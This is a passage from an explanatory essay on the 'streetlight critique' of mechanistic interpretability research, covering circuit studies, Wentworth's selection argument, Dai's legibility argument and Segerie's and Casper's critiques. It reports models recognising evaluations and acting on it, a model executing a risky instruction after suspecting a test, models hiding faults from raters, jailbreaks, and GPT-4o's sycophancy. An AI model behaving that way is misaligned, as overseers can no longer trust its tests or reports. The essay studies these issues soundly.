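# The streetlight critique of mechanistic interpretability in AI alignment

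## What interpretability researchers do, and what the streetlight comparison says

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and computations that produce it. Their work is among the most popular kinds of research in AI alignment, the field that works on making AI systems do what people intend. Proponents of the streetlight critique argue that researchers crowd into interpretability because its problems are tractable, meaning that effort on them produces visible progress, and because the results help their careers, while the problems that matter most for safety get less attention. Defenders reply that tractability is a sound reason to choose a problem. Some add that nobody can establish that an AI system is safe without the kind of shared methods and checkable results that interpretability researchers are trying to build.

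Neural networks need explaining because nobody specifies their behaviour in advance. A network consists of simple units, called neurons, joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, billions of them in large models, until the network does well at a task such as predicting the next word of a text. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) points out that developers design the rules of training but not the resulting behaviours.

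Interpretability researchers try to work backwards from the finished network. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) divide the job into breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis. They say somebody understands a network's decisions if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

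### A circuit that closes quotation marks

In the programming language Python, quoted text must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that it began with. A model that writes Python has to keep track of which kind opened the text. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code and looked for the parts that do this.

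They found two neurons close to the input. One responds to any quotation mark, single or double. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Each carries what researchers call a feature, a pattern of internal activity that matches a concept a person can name. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines features more exactly, as directions in activation space. If a layer has a thousand neurons, their activity at any moment is a list of a thousand numbers, which is a point in a thousand-dimensional activation space. A feature's direction may correspond to a single neuron, as it does here, or combine many.

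Ten layers later, an attention head, a component that moves information from one position in the text to another, uses the first feature to find the opening mark. It copies the value of the second feature to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching mark. The mechanism has 12 small parts and 9 connections. Researchers call a set of connected parts that together do one job a circuit.

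At this stage the circuit is still a hypothesis, which researchers test by interfering with the network and watching the output. Gao and colleagues froze chosen parts at their average value so that those parts carried no information about the current text, a kind of removal called ablation. The model still closed its strings correctly when they froze everything outside the circuit, but its performance collapsed when they froze only the circuit. So the circuit is both sufficient and necessary for the task. Researchers usually use experiments like these to measure faithfulness, the degree to which a proposed explanation matches what the network computes.

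A good explanation should also predict something new, and one from the same study did. It concerned another circuit, which determines whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average until the model left out the second bracket. The model did leave it out, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

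The team worked to make these examples unusually clean. They forced nearly all the weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models, and got circuits roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. They interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each still took a researcher about a day. Gao and colleagues think models built this way are unlikely to ever match the abilities of the leading ones.

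A single neuron in an ordinary network often serves several unrelated functions, so researchers need other tools. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity into many components, few of them active at once, in the hope that each has a readable meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats these components only as candidates whose meaning and causal role still need checking. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's internal activity to change its behaviour.

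Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to study Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers suppressed its features for Texas and activated those for California, it answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model identifies the state as a step toward naming the capital. The method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

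Interventions can mislead researchers, though. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, describes a case in which an intervention changed a model's answer by opening a pathway the model had not been using. Conversely, a part that a network does use can look dispensable when researchers remove it, if the network has a backup pathway. Success at steering a model is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks because, as the survey concludes, a feature can be useful for controlling a model even when the explanation of that feature is wrong.

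### Why good behaviour in tests may not settle safety

The alignment problem is how to get AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend, and to keep them doing so as they become more capable. Testing a system's behaviour can miss failures, because two quite different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour on every test and different behaviour on other inputs. For example, the bracket-counting model would have passed any test made up of short lists.

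Testers can add longer lists once somebody thinks of them, but it is harder to know what to do about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mix of evaluation and real-use transcripts and asked which were which. A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing earns 0.5 and perfect sorting earns 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

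That measures ability, and a model that can spot a test need not act on it. The evidence on behaviour is more mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that includes models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the rest. The other two open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when their reasoning suggested suspicion. Yet *SayDo* reports no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, a model identified the scene as a simulated test in its reasoning and noted that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour, then carried out the risky instruction anyway.

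Even so, the possibility means that a good test result establishes less. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a case at OpenAI in which training against covert misbehaviour reduced the misbehaviour that testers saw but also made the models more aware of their situation. The improvement may have come partly from better behaviour and partly from better recognition of tests, and observing more outputs under test conditions will not easily separate the two.

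Verification means establishing that a model is safe, including in situations where nobody tested it. This seems to call for evidence about the model's mechanism as well as its behaviour, which is much of the appeal of looking inside. Almost everyone in the dispute would like to have such evidence. They disagree about whether present interpretability research is likely to produce it, and about why so many people do this research.

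### The drunk and the lamp

A policeman finds a drunk man searching for his keys under a streetlight and helps him look. After a few minutes, the policeman asks whether the man is sure he lost them there. The man says no, he lost them in the park, but this is where the light is.

The joke is at least a century old. In *Joke*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2013) traced it to the *Boston Herald* of 24 May 1924, in which a man crawls around Copley Square looking for a two-dollar bill he dropped on Atlantic Avenue. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan brought it into the study of science in 1964, under the name of the drunkard's search. He applied it first to his own profession, because he thought philosophers of science spent too much effort on tidy reconstructions of scientific reasoning and too little on the reasoning scientists actually use. He thought the same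 habit spoiled much work in behavioural science. The phrase soon became the title of an MIT working paper, *The drunkard's search in behavioral science* (Farris, 1968). This kind of search is now usually called the streetlight effect, which means searching where it is easiest to look instead of where the thing sought is likely to be. *Streetlight Effects* (Khurana, 2023) classes it as an observational bias that affects what scientists choose to study.

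A group can end up searching under the streetlight through choices that look reasonable to each member. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants explored projects of unknown value. When the experimenters revealed the value of one enticing project, participants were more inclined to leave exploration to one another, so the group produced less new data. Breakthroughs became rarer and payoffs fell.

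John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) is the best-known use of the comparison in AI safety. It opens with the joke and applies it to most of the field.

### Puzzles and pressing problems

Both sides also borrow from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn used the term "normal science" for research that solves well-defined puzzles within shared assumptions, methods and model examples. He called the model examples "paradigms". In the chapter "The Route to Normal Science", he describes them as achievements impressive enough to win people over from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave plenty of problems to solve.

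A field is pre-paradigmatic when its researchers have no shared paradigm. Before Newton, one school of optics held that light was particles emitted by objects, another that it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and another that something came out of the eye as well. Every writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and wrote as much against the other schools as about light. Research on electricity was in a similar state until Benjamin Franklin's work gave most researchers a common starting point. They could then stop arguing over fundamentals and study chosen effects in detail.

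The passage in Kuhn most relevant to the streetlight critique is about what counts as a puzzle. His test is whether a problem surely has a solution, regardless of its importance. Pieces drawn at random from two different jigsaws are not a puzzle, because they may not fit together. Really pressing problems, such as finding a cure for cancer or a lasting peace, are often not puzzles either. Kuhn writes that a paradigm can even "insulate the community from those socially important problems" that do not fit the puzzle form, because its concepts and instruments provide no way of stating them.

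The passage suits critics of interpretability very well, but Kuhn did not mean it as a complaint. He goes on to say that such problems can be a distraction, and that normal science seems to advance so fast partly because scientists stick to problems that only their own lack of ingenuity should keep them from solving. In his account, the streetlight comparison also fits fields that do not yet have a paradigm, where researchers mostly collect whatever facts are easy to get because they have no reason to look for harder ones. Lindsey and colleagues call interpretability pre-paradigmatic, but others would dispute the label, so it is not obvious which of Kuhn's descriptions fits.

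### Two claims, and two senses of "legible"

The drunk in the joke admits that his keys are elsewhere and that he is searching under the streetlight because of the light. Critics of interpretability have to argue for the equivalent of both points, which are separate claims. One is a value claim, that different work would matter more for safety. The other is a causal claim, that people choose the field because it is tractable, legible and good for careers.

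A graduate might take up interpretability because the experiments are quick and jobs are available, and her work might later expose a dangerous model that had passed every test. The causal claim would then be true of her, but the value claim would be false of her work. Another researcher might turn down easier, better-paid work because he is wrongly convinced that interpretability is the best hope for safety. In his case the value claim holds and the causal claim fails. He is like a man who searches under the lamp because he believes he dropped his keys there. Wentworth himself grants that the easy problems could still turn out to be the right ones, even if researchers end up on them in the way he describes.

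The causal claim does have some bearing on the value claim. If people went into interpretability mainly because they judged it important, the size of the field would be some evidence of its importance. That evidence is much weaker if they chose it because it was easier to work on. The causal claim therefore weakens one argument for interpretability, but it isn't an argument against it.

Philosophers of science used to draw a similar distinction between how someone comes to think of an idea and whether the idea is justified. Kuhn rejected that distinction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains. The streetlight dispute still needs something like it, because the two claims call for different evidence. Surveys, career histories and funding records can help show why people chose the field, but the only evidence of its worth is how people have used its findings or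 could use them.

People also apply the word "legible", which means easy for outsiders to recognise and judge, to two different things. A research result is legible when funders and employers can see that the researcher has achieved something. The quotation-mark circuit is very legible because it comes with a diagram, a count of parts and an experiment that anyone with the model can repeat. A safety problem is legible when company leaders and governments can see that it exists and that they ought to deal with it. A chatbot that explains how to make a weapon is a legible problem, but a subtle flaw in the argument that a model's goals will stay stable as it grows more capable probably isn't, even if the flaw is serious.

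A researcher can produce highly legible results about a problem that no minister would recognise, or have little to show for years of work on one that any minister would. The two senses of "legible" also raise different worries. One is that researchers may choose a topic because it produces legible results, whether or not the topic matters. The other is that companies and governments would have dealt with legible problems anyway, so extra work on them adds less safety than it seems to.

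## The argument that research drifts towards easy problems

John Wentworth published *The Field of AI Alignment* in December 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers discuss their field. He had hoped that alignment would acquire a paradigm and then move faster, but he now considered that hope basically dead. He argued that the field had formed some shared ideas, but that the ones that spread best gave people easy problems to work on, whether or not humanity's survival plausibly depended on solving them.

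Wentworth takes this diagnosis as given. A proper defence would have to answer every researcher's account of why their own work matters, which he reckons would take hundreds of pages. Instead, he links to older criticisms of particular research plans and asks how the field got into this state. His post is about most of alignment research and does not discuss interpretability. People who use it against interpretability are extending his argument, which Wentworth himself is reluctant to do.

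### Alice, Bob and the grant renewal

His main explanation is a story about two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who each get a few months' funding to try alignment research. Alice chooses a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. The usual example is a system that guards a diamond and could learn to fool the security camera. Its owners want it to tell them whether the diamond is still there, even when the camera picture looks fine. Bob chooses debate, where two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, in the hope that each will expose the flaws in the other's case.

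After a few months, Alice understands much better why her problem is hard. She correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and leaves to work on technical questions in AI governance. Had she stayed, she might have burned out, or her funders might have noticed that she had no results to show them. Bob has some small but tangible results. Wentworth thinks they don't bring anyone closer to solving any problem that is likely to matter, but Bob feels he is making progress, and his funders keep funding him.

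Nobody in the story behaves badly. The funders reward progress because they can see it. They can't easily measure how much Bob's work affects humanity's chances, so they can't easily select for that.

The effect could be strong even if nobody changes their mind about what is important. Suppose that 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and that each year funders renew 20% of the first group and 80% of the second. After one year, 10 and 40 remain. After two years, 2 and 32 remain, so 94% of those left work on easy problems. The ratio of easy to hard quadruples every year because 80% is four times 20%.

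In a real field new people keep arriving, which weakens the effect. If 50 newcomers join each side every year, the hard side levels off at about 63 people and the easy side at 250, so 80% of the field works on easy problems. Among those who have won at least one renewal, the share is 94%. These more experienced people supervise the newcomers, review their applications and tell them what a good project looks like. If newcomers follow their example, the easy side will soon attract more of them than the hard side.

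The renewal rates are hypothetical, and Wentworth's story doesn't specify any. But research will drift towards easy problems as long as funders renew easy work more often than hard work, which is a modest assumption.

### Why popularity proves so little

This calculation does not take the value of the research into account. With the same renewal rates, 94% of the survivors end up on easy problems whether the easy problems or the hard ones are what matter for safety. The figure is therefore not evidence for either case, which is why Wentworth can concede that the easy problems may be the right ones and still stand by his model.

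To show that a lopsided field is also misallocated, a critic has to show that an additional person would do more good working on the hard problems than on the easy ones. Alice's story doesn't show this, because by Wentworth's own account she was making no progress and was right to think so. If the 48 people who stopped working on the hard problems were all like her, the field lost very little when they left. The loss was significant only if some of them would have made progress with more time, or if funders could have found better people to replace them.

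The story also stipulates that Alice is "correctly" discouraged and Bob is wrongly encouraged, but real researchers have to make these judgements themselves. One commenter on the post objected that no theoretical argument rules out progress on either problem, and that researchers often give up on a promising approach at the first apparent obstacle. If Alice did that, then she made the mistake and Bob's funders made a reasonable decision.

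Funders also have difficulty telling slow progress from no progress. Einstein was about sixteen when he began to wonder what he would see if he chased a beam of light, and twenty-six when he published special relativity. Five years in, a funder would have had trouble telling him from someone who was stuck. A funder who waits ten years for results will support the occasional Einstein and many people who never produce anything. So the bias towards visible progress could be hard to remove even if everyone agreed that it did harm.

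Leo Gao, first author of the study that found the quotation-mark circuit, raised a different objection, that in many fields most work is bad, partly because of bad incentives, and a few people do good work anyway. It would be odd to expect better of alignment. Wentworth replied that the amount of bad work bothered him less than the fact that it was what spread. This is a fair answer if true, because a field can ignore bad work more easily than its own most influential ideas. Gao's counterexample was research that made language models more capable. Several papers that now look most important, including the one that introduced GPT-2, were unpopular or almost unnoticed among academics at the time, and the field advanced regardless.

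### Companies and convenient theories

Wentworth describes a special case of selection inside AI companies. A hypothetical chief executive called Sam wants to win the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, and needs a safety strategy. He consults two thinkers. One believes that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing, while the other holds views that, read generously, might sometimes permit racing. Sam adopts the second thinker's view, and the version that spreads through his company is more favourable to racing than the thinker's own.

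Whether Sam wants political cover or is sincerely worried but bad at noticing his own rationalisations, the result is the same. He chooses theories that would require him to change little, whereas Alice and Bob's funders choose between people based on their output. A later reviewer on LessWrong, who disliked most of *The Field of AI Alignment*, agreed that companies certainly have an incentive to think alignment is easy.

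Interpretability would suit Sam well because a company can promise to inspect a model's internal workings without promising to delay building it. Outsiders therefore have a reason to give less weight to a company's enthusiasm as evidence that the research is valuable, though interpretability could be both convenient and valuable.

### Carol turns back

Selection explains who stays in the field, but Wentworth doesn't think it explains everything, because he sees newcomers move towards easy problems before any funder has judged them. His third character, Carol, is also working on eliciting latent knowledge when she notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. Nobody would then see its failures, so nobody could fix it by trial and error. She briefly wonders whether she could solve the problem without relying on the sensors.

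At that moment, Wentworth says, Carol is thinking about the real problem for the first time. She sees nowhere to start, and within seconds she flinches and goes back to something easier.

She finds her reasons afterwards. She may add a simplifying assumption and say that the problem is impossible without it. She may say that the easier version is useful partial progress, or that it will help align near-term systems that can then help with the harder ones. Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't consider the matter, because the people around her treat her work as useful and that is enough encouragement.

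Wentworth's evidence is mostly what he has seen of other researchers. The nearest thing to an experiment is a workshop on the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, where participants tried to work out the whole solution to a level before making a move. He says the workshop very reliably reproduced the first of Carol's habits, with people adding an assumption and then claiming the level was impossible without it. So the flinch probably happens, at least with puzzles, but it is much less clear how often it determines what an alignment researcher works on for years.

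The theory is also hard to test against what researchers say about themselves. According to Wentworth, someone who is flinching will always find a rationalisation, and another when argued out of the first. Some people may behave like this, but then no defence that a researcher offers can count against the diagnosis. Several of Carol's reasons are respectable, and scientists simplify problems all the time. Whether her simplification is a flinch or good judgement depends on whether the easier problem leads back to the hard one, and finding that out requires studying the problems rather than Carol.

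Other readers were blunter, though both sides offered only anecdotes. One said their least favourite kind of LessWrong post was "armchair psychologizing" about opponents' supposed cognitive deficits. Another doubited that the flinch happens much, because people in alignment win approval by pointing out new difficulties. Someone else replied that five years earlier researchers had openly said that the real problems were too hard, that they needed to eat and have friends, and that they would therefore work on something else that funders might regard as related.

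Wentworth draws his remedy from Carol's story. He argues that people who see a way into the hard problem have no reason to flinch from it, so the field should recruit people who can see one. He thinks this takes roughly the technical skill of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and says he met such people at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. In the discussion he explained that he meant physicists' broad knowledge of applied mathematics more than their raw intelligence, because people usually find a way into a new problem by noticing that it resembles one they know. He blames the shortage of such people on university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He says these clubs had been the main route into alignment and had supplied fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates.

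Wentworth seems to have been wrong on that last point, at least about MATS, a large training programme for new alignment researchers. A MATS representative replied that only about 20% of participants in its last four or so rounds had been undergraduates, and that about half were working professionals. Student groups ranked sixth among the main sources of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, an introductory course, LessWrong and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. These figures cover only one programme, and someone who arrives through a recommendation may have first heard of alignment at a student club, but Wentworth had offered no figures for his claim.

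The mistake weakens his remedy more than his main argument. Selection would favour easy problems whatever the newcomers' background or ability, because funders can't judge the value of a physicist's unfinished theory any better than a student's.

### What Wentworth and Soares make an exception for

In his exchange with Gao under the post, Wentworth said that he did not usually count interpretability as part of the work he was criticising. He considered its culture much closer to what he imagined for a field free of the streetlight effect. He thought that 90% of interpretability work was bad, usually in ways that reflected the streetlight effect, but the pressures that determined which ideas spread seemed not too bad to him. He would call the field plausibly on track to handle the core problems of alignment if the world had about ten times as long as it appeared to have.

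That is very different from the version of the critique people often associate with him. He seems to object to interpretability mainly because it is too slow.

One of the older posts he cites to support his diagnosis makes a similar exception. In 2022 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed a series of alignment plans and asked whether each one dealt with what he considers the hard part of the problem. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will suddenly begin to generalise far beyond its training, while its alignment will not. He calls this the sharp left turn. Truthfulness training, for example, may produce a system that tells the truth in every situation like those in its training, but Soares sees no reason for the habit to survive once the system becomes much more capable and starts to think in new ways.

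He concluded that most newcomers to alignment end up doing research that seems doomed to him, because its goals barely overlap with this problem. He summarized the outlook as "death by problem not assailed". But he made an exception for interpretability, which he endorsed and wanted humanity to put more effort into.

He endorses interpretability research but has low expectations for it. He thinks it could solve the hard part by itself only if the tools kept working on difficult concepts after the sharp left turn, the system were built so that people could direct it at a chosen goal, and the tools gave people enough understanding to do so. He doubts that any of these conditions would hold. He compares a related plan to scanning animals' brains throughout evolution. The scientists decode the visual cortex and make good progress right up to primates. Then one species invents language and abstract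 mathematics, and the scanner that could show what an animal was looking at is not much help in understanding that species' thoughts about topology.

Soares also complained that interpretability researchers had set their sights on "much lower and more achievable targets" than understanding a mind well enough to reshape it. This applies the streetlight critique to choices within the field. Interpretability can be a good subject even if its researchers keep choosing the easiest questions. Starting with simple-looking circuits, as Gao's team did, is a sensible way to test a new method, and it becomes a worry only if nobody moves on to harder ones.

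### Short projects and transferable skills

Other alignment researchers have applied the argument to interpretability more directly. In an online discussion of why the field is so popular, one said that people can make progress in it, the projects are well defined and feedback comes quickly. Most research that could help align a system more capable than people has none of these advantages, and the researcher called working on it soul-grinding.

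Current advice to newcomers to interpretability is to spend no more than a month on the basics and then practise on projects of one to five days. A student can test a hypothesis about a circuit and know by the end of the week that it was wrong. Alice could spend a year on eliciting latent knowledge without getting an answer that clear.

Academics and hiring committees can also recognise a good interpretability experiment, even if they find talk of superintelligence strange. Another participant added that nearly everyone accepts progress in interpretability as progress towards alignment, so researchers rarely have to explain how their work would make an AI system safe. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that the field is probably too popular relative to other alignment research, although he thinks it still needs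 people.

Interpretability also offers better job prospects. A year spent on it teaches a graduate to run experiments on large models and write the code for them, skills that AI companies pay very well for. If no safety position turns up, she has a realistic chance of getting an ordinary machine-learning job. A year spent on the philosophy of rational agents gives her much less to fall back on. So a graduate who thinks the two subjects are equally important, and isn't sure of succeeding in either, has a good reason to choose interpretability.

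The career argument is hard to distinguish from a more innocent explanation, that people who already like machine-learning engineering choose alignment research that uses it. It also complicates the selection model, because transferable skills make interpretability easier to leave as well as to enter. If many trained researchers move to better-paid work on making models more capable, the field could attract a large share of newcomers but keep a smaller share of experienced people than the selection model alone would suggest.

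The participants disagreed most about AI companies' motives. The discussion began when one participant compared interpretability to the American space programme of the 1960s, and guessed that the programme would have had far less money if its work had not overlapped with national security. AI companies might favour interpretability for a similar reason, because understanding models better helps to make them more capable. The reply was that no major advance in capabilities had yet depended on interpretability. Training models on people's ratings of their answers was far more useful commercially, and plenty of other research looked just as attractive to a machine-learning company.

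One participant thought this underrated the influence of Chris Olah, a founder of the field, whose work had shaped how many engineers think about neural networks. That may well be true, but a company that responds to commercial incentives will usually neglect benefits this diffuse, because its competitors enjoy them too. Olah's influence therefore isn't a very convincing explanation of why a particular company pays for interpretability.

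A narrower claim about hiring fared better. Its proponent argued that companies like to sponsor internships and junior posts in interpretability because they know how to judge the work and expect some recruits to move into capabilities research later. A sceptic doubted that anyone at Google DeepMind reasoned this way when hiring for interpretability, but found it plausible for junior posts at Anthropic. The sceptic also guessed that direct commercial value accounted for less than half of companies' funding for safety staff working to prevent an AI takeover.

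Both thought it likely that some people enter interpretability partly for the career benefits. But a company may have different motives from the people it hires. If a graduate chooses the field as career insurance and her employer only wants safer models, career benefits explain why she entered the field but not why the company funds it.

### When solving a visible problem makes things worse

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, goes beyond the worry about wasted effort on easy problems and argues that work on some safety problems could do harm even when it succeeds. He thinks company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to allow the release of an AI system while it has an unsolved problem that is legible to them, but may well allow it if the problem is illegible.

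Suppose that a visible problem will take ten years to solve and a hidden one will take eight. The company's leaders wait until the visible problem is solved and release the system in year ten, when both problems have solutions. Now suppose that extra researchers join the work on the visible problem and cut the time to six years. Their success leaves the world worse off, because the leaders see nothing else wrong and release the system in year six, two years before anyone solves the hidden problem.

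Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for anyone worried about human extinction. He thinks making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for the solution. He adds that researchers and funders often can't see the problems that leaders can't see. This connects his argument to Wentworth's, since the funders who renew Bob's grant may also be steering him towards the problems that companies would have solved without him.

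Wentworth was wary of arguments like Dai's, which advise people not to improve something because others will respond badly. Dai answered that the usual case against making AI systems more capable has much the same form. Wentworth's own concern was that people often make illegible problems worse while solving legible ones. In his example, a model trained on human ratings may learn to hide faults that would lower its ratings, because raters can reward only what looks good.

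The most common objection to *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* was that leaders may not wait for even legible problems to be solved. One reader pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", a highly legible problem. If leaders will release the system in year six regardless, the extra researchers in the example only help, because one problem gets solved instead of none.

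Dai replied that his argument still holds if it is limited to problems that would actually delay a release. This is a reasonable repair, but it makes the argument considerably narrower. Anyone applying it now has to know which problems a company would wait to solve, and the Grok episode suggests that there may not be many. Dai thinks, for example, that most companies would not release a model that helps build biological weapons on request or one that says it wants to make humanity extinct.

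Another objection is that problems often become legible because researchers have found a way to demonstrate them in an experiment, and that is also when they become easier to solve. Researchers who avoid them at that point could be abandoning them just as the work begins to produce results. Dai had anticipated a related reply, which he credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that researchers may have to solve a visible problem before they can solve a hidden one.

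Interpretability could fall on either side of Dai's distinction. If a company would hold a model back until it could inspect the model's reasoning, better inspection tools could bring the release forward and create the risk that Dai describes. But researchers might also use those tools to show a company's leaders that a model has a dangerous goal that no behavioural test had revealed. That would turn an illegible problem into a legible one, which is the kind of work that Dai values most.

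## The argument that interpretability does little for safety

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made the best-known case against interpretability's value for safety in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He doubts that interpretability will expose dangerous goals that other methods miss. He began by answering Neel Nanda's list of twenty theories of impact, which are accounts of the steps by which a piece of research would reduce the risk from AI. Segerie thought nearly all of them failed, so he came to regret having taught interpretability and steered students towards it.

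He makes five main claims. Other methods usually do the same job better. Danger comes from what a whole model does, so a list of its features can't show that it is safe. A deceptive model may not be planning any deception when researchers inspect it. Many risks would remain even if interpretability succeeded completely. The research could also do harm, by giving people false confidence or helping companies build more capable AI.

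Segerie says he deliberately overstated the claims so that readers would argue with particular points. More than a year later, he reviewed the essay and gave each claim a rough probability of having been right. He had become more optimistic about the field, mainly because sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, but he stood by his advice about priorities.

### Doing the job without looking inside

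In many of Segerie's examples, researchers discovered a behaviour before interpretability researchers explained it. Researchers measured how well models copy repeated sequences and found that the ability appears suddenly during training. Interpretability researchers later linked the change to particular attention heads. Researchers had also noticed "grokking", in which a network that has memorised its training examples abruptly starts to get new ones right, before anyone explained it by examining the network's internals. Nobody needed interpretability to find jailbreaks, the prompts that get round a model's safety training. If Google DeepMind announced that it had caught a model deceiving people, Segerie would expect it to have done so mostly through ordinary prompting.

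In his review he put the probability of this claim at between 30% and 70%. He still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat older methods at a practical task outside toy problems, but he wasn't confident that this would last. He made a partial exception for Schut and colleagues (2023), who identified concepts inside the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to skilled players. His essay had argued that people learn from such programs by watching them play, and he still thought the chess result was closer to a very detailed study of behaviour.

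The claim is now too sweeping. Some auditors have since done better at finding the cause of a planted flaw when they had tools for reading a model's internal activity. But other trials found no reliable benefit from several of the field's best-known tools, so the claim may still hold in most cases.

Stephen Casper, who works on interpretability, thinks that researchers have been slow to make such comparisons. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), a series of posts, he asks why a field so central to plans for safe AI has produced so few tools that engineers use. The second post, *EIS II*, contains a parable based on a real failure in 2015, when Google's image software labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. Casper imagines a brilliant interpretability researcher who traces the fault to a set of neurons and weights and publishes five kinds of evidence for her explanation.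 Somebody edits the model accordingly, and it starts labelling gorillas as people. A second researcher, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contain very few photographs of Black people. He adds more, retrains the model and mostly fixes the problem.

Casper's moral is that people shouldn't "grade different classes of solutions each on different curves". If the aim is to fix the model, an explanation of the fault shouldn't be rated higher for being clever. The parable isn't evidence that the data fix is better, because Casper made up both outcomes. One reader pointed out that Google's actual remedy, at least as of 2018, was to stop the software from labelling anything a gorilla.

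Segerie thinks the safety community breaks this rule all the time. In 2023 researchers found strings of text that defeated the safety training of leading language models, without explaining anything inside the models. He suspects the community would have been thrilled if interpretability researchers had done the same thing by studying circuits. Casper lists six achievements of this kind by researchers outside the circuits tradition, such as finding and disabling the neurons responsible for a bias, and asks readers how impressed they would be to hear that circuit researchers had managed them.

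Casper's complaint became sharper in May 2024, when Anthropic published a paper that used sparse autoencoders to find features in one of its commercial models and changed the model's behaviour by turning some of them up. In *EIS XIII* (2024), he judged that the paper had met three of the ten predictions he had published about it, including a proof of concept for a useful kind of task, but had not shown that the method could compete with other ways of removing a harmful behaviour. He called the results "streetlight demos". The team could choose its examples after seeing which features gave striking results. He would have preferred a list of changes fixed in advance and a comparison with methods such as further training.

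Casper still thought the work was good science, and one reader replied that it was important in itself to find out whether the technique worked on a large model at all. Another answered the parable by comparing interpretability to early electric cars, which were worse than petrol cars in every way except their promise, and which people were right to judge gently. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more broadly to measuring the field's progress by results on practical safety tasks. It argues that interpretability researchers put effort into trying to understand a model and then have to compete with people who don't, so a field that keeps only the methods that beat the competition may discard the ones that explain the most.

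These are good reasons to fund young research, but they don't make a demonstration a safety benefit. Judging results leniently makes sense when deciding whether to fund another five years of work, but very little sense when deciding whether to release a model. Progress on the electric car was also measurable in a way that progress in interpretability isn't, since anyone could check the car's range and price and see that it was catching up.

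### A defender without a success story

Christopher Potts loves interpretability research but agrees with its critics about safety. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) rejects nearly all of the objections he hears most often. He leaves the hardest-hitting one for last, which is that interpretability isn't helping with safety. He is optimistic about the long run, but he thinks the safety gains so far have come mostly from testing behaviour, adjusting training by trial and error, and designing the surrounding software well.

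Potts's example is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that became extremely sycophantic, flattering its users and agreeing with them far too readily. People detected the problem from the model's behaviour and found the causes through informal analysis. OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for the sycophancy, and no analysis of the model's internals gave a warning. He writes that if interpretability had played a meaningful part, this would have convinced him of its value for safety.

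The example is weaker than it first looks, because GPT-4o's flattery was obvious to users, while the best argument for interpretability concerns failures that don't show in behaviour. But the case still counts somewhat against interpretability. OpenAI knew the symptom, had full access to the model and badly wanted a fix, yet interpretability apparently contributed little. A hidden problem should be harder to find when nobody knows the symptom.

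Potts also says that if his livelihood and reputation depended on judging the risk from a particular model, he would spend most of his effort on adversarial testing. Large and varied teams of people and AI systems would try to make the model fail, and he would rely on them for his near-term judgements. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to break down as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial.

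That division of labour is reasonable, and it gives the field a real but deferred role. Potts advises interpretability researchers to pursue more theory, richer studies of things people care about and more concrete improvements to models. More surprisingly, he also wants the field to diversify away from AI safety. So the field could be flourishing scientifically, as he thinks it is, without being the best place for someone whose only concern is catastrophe.

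### What a list of features leaves out

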